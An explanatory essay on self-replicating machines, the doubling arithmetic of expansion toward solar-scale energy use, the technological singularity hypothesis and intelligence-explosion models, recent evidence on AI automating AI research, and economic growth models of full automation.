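# Self-replicating machines, expansion into space and the technological singularity: what economic and physical models support

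## Self-replicating machines, doubling times and what would have to be true

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or a set of factories and robots that builds a working copy of itself from raw materials. Nobody has built one from metal and electronics that runs without people. Because each copy could make more copies, some writers expect that an automated industry with this ability would outgrow the Earth, surround the Sun with energy collectors and spread to other stars. They often link that future to the technological singularity, a hypothesised period in which technical progress accelerates beyond human control or prediction. Their forecast starts from a result in the theory of machines that is more than seventy years old and from the arithmetic of repeated doubling.

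### Von Neumann's scheme

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine reproduction in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He began by asking how living things can reproduce without becoming simpler, and how some have become far more complex over evolutionary time. One would expect machines to become simpler with each generation, because a machine tool is usually more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another machine needs a full plan of it.

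To study self-replication, von Neumann imagined a four-component machine floating in a reservoir. The reservoir held an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of elementary part, such as girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut, and switches that pass signals.

- The constructor takes a description of any machine, gathers parts and builds that machine.
- The copier takes a description and makes a duplicate of it, whatever it describes.
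- The controller switches the other two on and off in the right order.
- The description is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape, with a pattern of side pieces encoding the steps of construction.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) express what a constructor does as the formula I_b + M_a → M_b, meaning that machine *a*, given the instructions for machine *b*, builds machine *b*. Reproduction is the special case in which the instructions describe machine *a* itself.

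1. The constructor, copier and controller start out joined together, carrying a tape that describes all three.
2. The controller switches on the constructor, which follows the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has no tape yet.
3. The controller switches on the copier, which duplicates the tape piece by piece without carrying out anything written on it.
4. The controller attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine and sets it loose.

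The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. If it only followed the instructions, its offspring would lack a tape and could not reproduce. Including the tape in the instructions would not help, because the tape would then have to contain a description of itself, which would contain a further description, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, identifies the double use of the tape as the step that avoids this regress.

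Von Neumann later quantified why a machine cannot contain its own full plan. In a version of the scheme set on a grid of squares, a square-by-square description takes up more than two squares of tape for every square of machine, so the description cannot fit inside the machine it describes. Copying the tape avoids this problem because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length. He also considered copying the machine directly, without a tape. Unlike a tape, which stays still, a working machine would change during inspection, because the copier would have to probe every part and would set some of them moving.

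If the tape also holds the plan of another product, the machine will build that product as well as a copy of itself, which matters a good deal for industry. Later generations inherit any chance error in the product's plan and can still reproduce, but an error in the plan of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann's result is about logic, and it assumes an unlimited supply of ready-made parts. *From Idea to Reality* points out that the theory did not deal with fuel or energy and that the machine could not repair itself. Von Neumann conceded that by taking the parts for granted he had left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half. Even the grid version was large, at roughly 200,000 squares for one machine and its tape, and programmers first ran a somewhat simplified version on a computer in 1995.

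### What living cells add

Engineers distinguish logical self-replication, which a program can perform, from physical self-replication. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020) ties the physical kind to metabolism, meaning that the machine has to take in energy and matter and use them to make its own parts. Living cells do this, which shows that physics allows it.

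Living cells also replicate in the way von Neumann described. A cell uses its DNA as instructions for making proteins, and before dividing it copies the same DNA letter by letter, whatever the letters encode. Al-Hashimi (2023) credits von Neumann's imaginary machine with explaining why every organism carries a description of itself. Von Neumann gave his lectures several years before James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953.

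A cell can replicate itself with a small genome. Biologists in Craig Venter's laboratory stripped a bacterium down to a near-minimal version, JCVI-syn3.0. According to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026), its genome encodes 438 proteins, and the function of about 15% of its genes is unknown. The genome is 531,000 letters long, which at two bits a letter is about 133 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

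*Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* (2025) explains, however, that the cell lacks the chemical pathways for making essential ingredients and has to absorb complex nutrients from its surroundings. In replicator design, this is called low closure, meaning that the cell makes only a limited share of its own parts and imports the rest. Plants have much higher closure. In *Eternity in six hours*, a study of travel between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns, and the smallest acorns weigh about a gram.

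Living cells show that a machine can copy itself, but they do it with carbon chemistry in water, assembling themselves molecule by molecule. No organism smelts aluminium or etches microchips, so cells offer encouragement but little evidence that an industry that does these things could reproduce itself.

### Exponential growth and the 13 and 44 doublings

A factory that makes 1,000 solar panels a day adds panels at a constant rate. If a factory instead builds one copy of itself each year, and every copy does the same, there are 1,024 factories after ten years and more than a million after twenty. This is exponential growth, in which the increase in each period is proportional to the amount already there. A quantity that starts at P₀ and grows at a continuous rate g reaches P₀e^(gt) after time t. Its doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, so a quantity growing steadily at 7% a year doubles roughly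 every ten years.

Power use is a convenient measure of how far such growth could go. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules. That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or roughly 20 (a terawatt is 10¹² watts).

A 2015 resolution of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) sets standard values of 1,361 watts for the sunlight falling on each square metre facing the Sun at the Earth's distance, and 6,378 kilometres for the Earth's radius at the equator. A disc of that radius intercepts about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 8,700 times present human energy use. Reaching that total from present use would take about 13 doublings, since 2¹³ is 8,192. *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, gives nearly the same total and lists about 31% of it as reflected by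 clouds and the ground. Reaching only the amount that the Earth absorbs would take about half a doubling less.

The Sun's whole output is 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts in the IAU figures, about 1.9 × 10¹³ times human use. That takes 44 doublings.

These counts are not very sensitive to the starting figure, since an error of a factor of two would change each by only one doubling. According to the Energy Institute review, two-thirds of today's energy supply is wasted as heat, so starting from the useful third would add between one and two doublings. The doubling time is less settled. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, which corresponds to a doubling every 41 years, but it grew six-fold over the past 75 years, or one doubling every 29 years. The table shows these rates and two faster ones, chosen only for comparison.

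| Doubling time | 13 doublings (all sunlight striking the Earth) | 44 doublings (the Sun's whole output) |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years (rate of 2025) | about 530 years | about 1,800 years |
| 29 years (average of the past 75 years) | about 380 years | about 1,280 years |
| 10 years | 130 years | 440 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |

At historical growth rates, reaching the Sun's output would take more than a thousand years. With a one-year doubling time, it would take less than a human lifetime. Most of the disagreement about replicating industry is about which row of the table applies, and for how long. The arithmetic can't settle this because it assumes that every input doubles along with the output, as von Neumann's reservoir of parts did. Real growth slows when ore, land, cooling or customers don't keep up.

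Writers often mark the same milestones with the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. As Ćirković (2016) quotes it, a type I civilisation uses about as much power as humanity did then (4 × 10¹² watts), type II uses the output of its star (4 × 10²⁶ watts), and type III uses energy on the scale of its galaxy. Many later authors follow the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who set type I at 10¹⁶ watts and allowed decimals. On this version of the scale, humanity is at a little over 0.7.

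### A chain of claims

Between a world that uses 20 terawatts and one that spreads among the stars lie at least six separate claims.

1. **AI automates mental work.** It takes over design, planning, research and supervision. This fails if a few tasks stay with people and hold up everything else.
2. **Robots automate physical work.** Excellent software could coexist for a long time with robots that are too clumsy, fragile or expensive to replace a maintenance crew.
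3. **Industry copies itself.** Mines, refineries, power plants and chip factories produce more of the same, with no people in the loop. One component that the system cannot make is enough to tie its growth to outside suppliers.
4. **Industry moves off the Earth.** It has to work in vacuum or low gravity, with unfamiliar ores. It might succeed technically and still lose out to cheaper production at home.
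5. **Industry captures much of the Sun's output.** The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors in orbit around the Sun. Material could run short, or demand for power could level off long before the 44th doubling.
6. **Industry reaches other stars.** A spacecraft has to survive the trip, slow down at the far end and start again with whatever it brought. Somebody also has to want to send it.

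Achieving one step does not guarantee the next. An economy could automate nearly all its work and never leave the Earth. Earlier steps can still matter if later ones fail. Factories that double every year would transform life on Earth even if no probe ever left for another star.

A long chain of claims is also less likely to hold than it seems when each step sounds reasonable. Suppose each claim had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. All six would then hold with a probability of 53%. At 70% each, the figure drops to 12%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Armstrong and Sandberg reasonably reply, about their own series of designs, that most requirements have alternatives, so each step may be achievable in several ways. A probe that cannot dodge dust, for instance, might carry a shield. That reply works better for engineering problems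 than for whether anyone would pay for the project.

### Possible, feasible, probable

"Plausible" can mean three things in this debate, and arguments often switch between them. A step is physically possible if no known law of nature forbids it. It is economically feasible if some actor could carry it out with resources it can obtain, at a cost the result would justify. It is probable if someone who could do it is likely to do it, which depends on motives, politics, rivals and accidents.

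Armstrong and Sandberg give two examples of the gap. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself at its destination, and a starship with human couples, life support, a large database and an onboard factory would count as one. They say such a ship can certainly exist but reject it as impractical because it would weigh thousands of tons and its crew would have "a whole host of social problems". At the other extreme, they cite a paper design for a molecular assembler weighing about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, less than any bacterium, and note that there is currently no engineering pathway to building it.

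Most of the literature on the later links uses exploratory engineering, which is reasoning about designs that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. Armstrong, in *The far future of intelligent life*, describes it as moving into the nebulous area between what we know we can do and what we know we cannot. An author picks a design well within physical limits and calculates the mass, energy and time it would require. A careful calculation can show that an objection from physics is mistaken, but not when the design will be built or what it will cost. Failure to find a design does not prove that none exists.

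Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is much easier to show that a project is compatible with physics than that it is plausible. To argue for plausibility, they add two assumptions: that over the long term people can reproduce under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. The first is supported by a decent record of copying and co-opting nature, and it allows for either programmed cells or robots. Their argument depends far more on the second, which assumes the first three links of the chain, so their calculations for the later links cannot count as support for the earlier ones. They also leave motive out of their engineering analysis, and remark that humanity is unlikely to focus on a single goal as much as their model assumes.

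The method's results also depend on how much of the work someone has done. Hein and Baxter, who apply it to spacecraft run by AI, found in 2018 that earlier writing on the subject seldom got beyond high-level concepts. Asked in MIRI's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014) whether settling most of the Milky Way would be fairly straightforward, Sandberg said he believed so, given the technology he and Armstrong had assumed, but that demonstrating it would take much more exploratory engineering.

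## The technological singularity as a hypothesis

The first claim in the chain, that AI takes over mental work, has a stronger form in which AI also speeds up its own improvement. If that is right, the robots, factories and spacecraft of the later claims could arrive much sooner than past rates of progress suggest. Writers usually discuss this idea under the name "technological singularity". The word goes back to von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation between them about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value, but only some of the people who apply the word to technology use it that precisely.

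### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good described the feedback in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument needs the step to repeat, with each system better at AI research than the last. It would count against Good's argument if AI matched the best human researchers without making research faster, or if the gains shrank each round until progress stalled. Nobody built such a machine in the twentieth century, though Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would.

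In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that once minds greater than ours shape events, people can no longer foresee what follows. He expected the technical means to create such minds within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Those dates are easy to check, but his claim about prediction is much harder to test because almost any surprising future fits it. It would be wrong if people's earlier forecasts kept coming true, and some surely would. For example, the Sun's output will stay the same however clever the machines are. The claim is more convincing about aims and institutions than about physical limits.

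The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity to come from the continuation of long trends, not a sudden break. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extrapolates these trends, above all the growth in how much computation a dollar buys. Kurzweil argues that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. If computing stopped getting cheaper for a long time and no new technology was emerging to replace the current one, that would count against his argument. Kurzweil also doubted that anything would literally become infinite. According to Ord, he preferred an equation whose solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

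One of these predictions can be true without the others. Computing could follow Kurzweil's curve even if AI adds little to research, and the intelligence explosion Good described could last a year or two and stop at a level people had predicted.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an explicit argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

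1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, disaster or deliberate restraint prevents the outcome. He defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so he is far more cautious than people who forecast an intelligence explosion in the next few years.

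The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about the premises. Chalmers supports the first by arguing that blind evolution produced human intelligence and that engineers could in principle emulate a brain. This premise has become easier to accept since 2010. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) mention one reason in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version that a computer can check. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a Millennium Prize for the problem, described it as apparently settled.

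The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers says the premise holds if they use an extendible method, meaning one that produces more intelligent systems as people improve it. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, but training neural networks has been so far, since more computing power and better algorithms have kept producing better systems.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the improvements compound without limit. If instead the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines improve forever but never become more than about 21% better than they were at the start. Chalmers's premises don't establish which of these series describes AI research. That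 requires a model of how ideas accumulate, and an older model of accelerating growth shows how such a model can go wrong.

### The population hyperbola

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The growth rate in their curve rose with the size of the population, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. This is called hyperbolic growth. The population in their curve was roughly proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is a fixed date in the future, so it doubles whenever the time left before T halves. Infinitely many halvings fit into a finite time, so the population becomes infinite at T. The best fit put T at Friday, 13 November 2026.

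The date has passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The formula was fairly accurate for a while, giving roughly 7 billion for 2000, when the true figure was 6.2 billion. For 2020 it gave about 27 billion, against 7.9 billion. It overshot because population growth slowed. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, just after the paper came out, and is now below 1%.

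The curve had a sensible mechanism behind it, since more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over about a million years the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population. One link in this mechanism failed when richer families began to have fewer children, a change with no earlier sign in two millennia of data.

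### When growth fades, holds steady or blows up

The same kind of feedback appears in the equation that economists use for the growth of ideas, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) E^l

In this model, technology grows at a proportional rate of E^l / A^b, where A is the level of technology and E is research effort. The exponent l measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and b measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. If research effort grows at n% a year, technology settles into exponential growth at l × n / b percent a year.

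AI changes this because the researchers are now part of the technology. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of AI software, A, doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so E becomes proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(l−b), which allows three outcomes.

- If l is smaller than b, the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress continues but fades in percentage terms.
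- If l equals b, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.
- If l is larger than b, the growth rate rises with A. The solution is A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(l−b)), which reaches infinity at T = 1 / ((l − b)g), where g is the growth rate at the start.

Researchers often summarise this with the ratio r = l/b, and ask whether it is above or below 1. Li and colleagues illustrate the explosive case (r > 1) with l = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which they take from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). If A starts growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 3.9 months because growth speeds up during that time. Each later doubling takes 24% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take just under 17 months in total.

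Few people, if any, expect that to happen. In this example the fortieth doubling would take less than five minutes, which is too little time to design, train and test a new AI system. Ord compares the infinity with singularities in physics, where a model that gives an infinite value has usually left out something that matters before that point. The date T is therefore an upper limit on how long the equation can describe the world. The curve may still be right before T, and even a short stretch of it could contain a very large change.

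The outcome is also sensitive to the exponents. Ord's version of the equation caps l at 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With l at 1 and b still at 1.01, r drops just below 1 and growth is no longer explosive. Li and colleagues quote one estimate of r with a 90% credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09, which allows for both fading and explosive growth.

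### How long each round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI developers work in rounds: they build a system, use it for research and train the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so total progress stays finite at every date, however large the gains. Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if rounds shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time.

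In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case in which AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speeds and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord objects that each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick rounds affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements.

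Ord therefore expects growth to start out exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents the blow-up. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of A still doubles about every 6.4 months, so a tenfold gain becomes a hundredfold gain and then a ten-thousandfold one. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would bring a decade of progress every year.

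*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to an explosion. It adds a second feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The model needs the same caution as the simpler equation because it reaches infinity, but it does show that feedback between sectors can make up for weak returns in any one of them.

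### How late an observer could tell

Li and colleagues also asked how much the date of a blow-up depends on chance, and how soon anyone could recognise one coming. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and more often as A rises. A hypothetical observer sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows both the starting rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if an explosion were under way. The observer must decide between steady exponential growth and an explosion, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table uses the same exponents and starting rate as before.

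| Size of each improvement | Blow-up date, 5–95% range | Improvements seen before deciding | Average time to decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 months | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 months | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9.7–31.9 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 6.9–57.0 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

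The observer can tell with most of the time still to go if progress consists of many small steps, but only days or weeks before the end if it comes in a few large jumps. The figures illustrate the model and do not forecast real AI development. A real observer would find this much harder, because nobody agrees on what counts as one improvement. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error.

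Ord shows that the percentage growth of a measure of AI can rise every month without the measure ever reaching infinity at a finite date. This would happen if the measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, although the first few months would look like the start of a hyperbola. He concludes that, without strong assumptions about the equation that governs growth, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He suggests that regulators ask AI companies to report their generation times.

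### Room before physical limits

Some limit must stop the process, and if that limit is low, speed matters much less. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) "effective compute" can still grow. Effective compute rises with better software, better chips or more chips.

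- **Software: about 12.** Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ calculations and assumes 10²⁹ for training a near-future AI model, which leaves five orders of magnitude before software learns as efficiently as a brain. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten. The midpoint of the total is 12.
- **Chip technology: about 6.** Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. Forethought converts this to 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, against about 10¹³ today. Only about two of the six orders of magnitude are available to chips of the current kind.
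- **Chip production: about 5 on Earth.** AI could take a hundred times its present share of electricity, and solar power on Earth could supply some 3,000 times the energy that the economy now captures. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another nine.

Better software alone could therefore raise effective compute a trillionfold, or about 40 doublings. Adding chip technology brings the total to 18 orders of magnitude, and adding chip production brings it to 23 on Earth or 32 with the whole output of the Sun. The figure for chip technology is the firmest because it rests on a known law. The software figure is the midpoint of a guess and depends on the assumption that a calculation in a brain is worth about as much as one in a computer. Ord also lists several lower ceilings, including the best that any neural network could do and the information missing from training data. Forethought's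 estimates make it hard to argue that AI is already near its limits, but they don't show how fast anyone could approach those limits.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This share does not measure how much faster the work went. If the other 74% took as long as before, and nothing else changed, research and development would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, automating 90% would allow up to a tenfold gain. As automation advances, the tasks that still need people therefore increasingly limit the overall speed.

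Even a fully automated laboratory would need computing power and time. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses whether finding better algorithms might require fast-growing computing power, and whether the time needed to train new AI systems could slow progress. Extra AI researchers would help less if they all had to share the same chips.

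Evidence on speed itself is harder to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further to reason and act as an assistant. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's loss figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed them for the evaluation group METR. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

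AI assistance is one possible cause, but there are more ordinary ones. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

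Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, though capabilities rose greatly. A sevenfold change in the slope of loss is therefore not evidence that overall progress changed sevenfold.

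Broader capability scores show smaller jumps. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, with steady trends before and after. The first jump came with reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. The second might be Anthropic making the same advance later. A single increase in speed looks quite unlike a feedback loop, in which the speed would keep rising.

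METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only close look that outsiders have had. It drew on confidential data, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

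Informed people interpret this record very differently. Some experts, according to GovAI, think AI could fully automate AI research and development within the next few years, while many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar divide between observers who see the start of Good's feedback loop and others who see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

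### What is measured and what is extrapolated

Good's version is a hypothesis in the ordinary sense because evidence could disprove it. Researchers have measured some of its parts: the share of research tasks that AI completes, its performance on test problems, and the past returns to research effort in a few areas of software. People did most of the research behind those returns, so it is an extrapolation to claim that r will stay above 1 through dozens of further doublings when AI does nearly all the research.

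AI could greatly accelerate technological progress even without runaway feedback, in which AI improves itself ever faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total mental work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. If AI became a good substitute for human researchers, total research effort would therefore rise sharply. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with mathematics and computer science advancing fastest and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments lagging behind.

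Greater efficiency may not mean greater intelligence, either. The A in most of these models measures how efficiently software does a given amount of work, and Ord points out that even with unlimited computing power, AI might remain weak at tasks where its answers cannot be checked automatically. In a factory, a person or machine must still carry out the answer, even if it is perfect.

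## What economic growth models say about full automation

Economists describe how people and machines turn knowledge into goods with a production function, an equation that gives an economy's output from its inputs. A standard version is

Y = B K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

where Y is yearly output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour and B is the level of technology. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because there aren't enough people to use the extra machines. Wear and tear, however, doubles along with the capital. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital stops growing once it is worth four years of output, because replacing worn-out equipment then takes up all the investment.

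From that point, output grows only if there are more workers or better technology makes each worker more productive. Factories can make more machines but not more workers, so labour limits growth. According to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), technology has raised labour productivity in developed countries by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

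### Machines that make machines

If machines could do every job, including building and repairing machines, labour would drop out of the equation and output would be proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Here A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, which is a different quantity from the A in the equation for ideas. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of capital wears out each year, capital changes at the rate

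dK/dt = sAK − dK

Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − d. If A is constant, capital and output grow exponentially for as long as the equation holds, even without new ideas. If new ideas raise A, growth accelerates. The table shows the growth rate and doubling time when 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Output per unit of capital (A) | 20% of output invested | 50% of output invested |
|---|---|---|
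| 0.4 | 3% a year, 23 years | 15% a year, 4.6 years |
| 1 | 15% a year, 4.6 years | 45% a year, 1.5 years |
| 2 | 35% a year, 2 years | 95% a year, 9 months |
| 5 | 95% a year, 9 months | 245% a year, 3 months |

The top row is close to the current ratio of output to capital in the United States, which produced about $29 trillion in 2024 with roughly $70 trillion of capital. If the machines that replaced workers were so expensive that a dollar of capital produced no more than it does now, the economy would grow by about 3% a year, so full automation doesn't make growth explosive by itself. Faster growth requires machines that cost less relative to what they produce. Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, are one way to estimate how large A could be.

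*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how cheap machine workers would have to be to produce explosive growth, which it defines as world output rising by more than 30% a year. It finds that each machine worker must cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. The paper puts the chips needed to match a human brain at about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough if chips were the only cost. If each worker also needed a $100,000 robot to do physical work, roughly the price the paper mentions for an industrial welding robot, the robot would make up most of the cost, and the same formula would require investing 83% of output.

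### Hanson's estimate

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) compares growth before and after machines become able to do any job. It assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year and that computer prices halve every two years. While people do the work, the economy in the model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs, for instance because customers want to be served by a person, and labour's weight in production falls from 25% to 5% instead of to zero, the economy doubles every 27 months.

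This result depends heavily on the assumption that machine workers get cheaper as fast as computers did. If their price stayed constant, Hanson's formula would give growth of only 4.3% a year even with full automation. That rate is lower than Y = AK might suggest because he assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, to keep his estimates conservative. He also cited his own projection of historical trends, which gave about 2025 as the median date for a shift to a doubling time of one or two years, but no such shift has happened.

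Trammell and Korinek add two results that make the AK case more plausible than it looks. First, full automation doesn't need a sudden breakthrough. If companies can build a robot that does any job, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, whatever its fixed price. Second, capital can grow at sA − d even if machines fully replace people only in making machines, while restaurants and hospitals still need staff. Consumption then grows more slowly, at a third of that rate in the simplest version if capital has a weight of one third in consumer goods. This second result is the relevant one for self-replicating industry, which can build more steelworks without building more restaurants.

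### What task-based models require

In practice, machines take over work a few tasks at a time. Task-based models describe this process, and their results depend mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task or input can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is zero, the economy needs everything in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If it is below one, economists call the tasks complements, and even unlimited amounts of some can't make up for a shortage of others.

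In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones find that if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, which they consider the natural case, growth explodes only when machines do every task. If the elasticity is exactly one, automating enough of the tasks in production and research can be enough, possibly as few as half of each. They also show that automation can approach completion without growth accelerating. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and the economy settles into steady growth. Workers do an ever smaller share of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the tasks they do are scarce and everything else depends on them.

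Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied what he calls a supply-side singularity. It requires an elasticity of substitution above one between information capital, such as computers and software, and the other inputs to production. Producers can then keep shifting towards the input that improves fastest. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. He tested US data for six signs of this process, and counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

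| Sign | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and hard to tell apart from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s, at 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Slightly slower than output since 1960 | Negative |
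| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity growth outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

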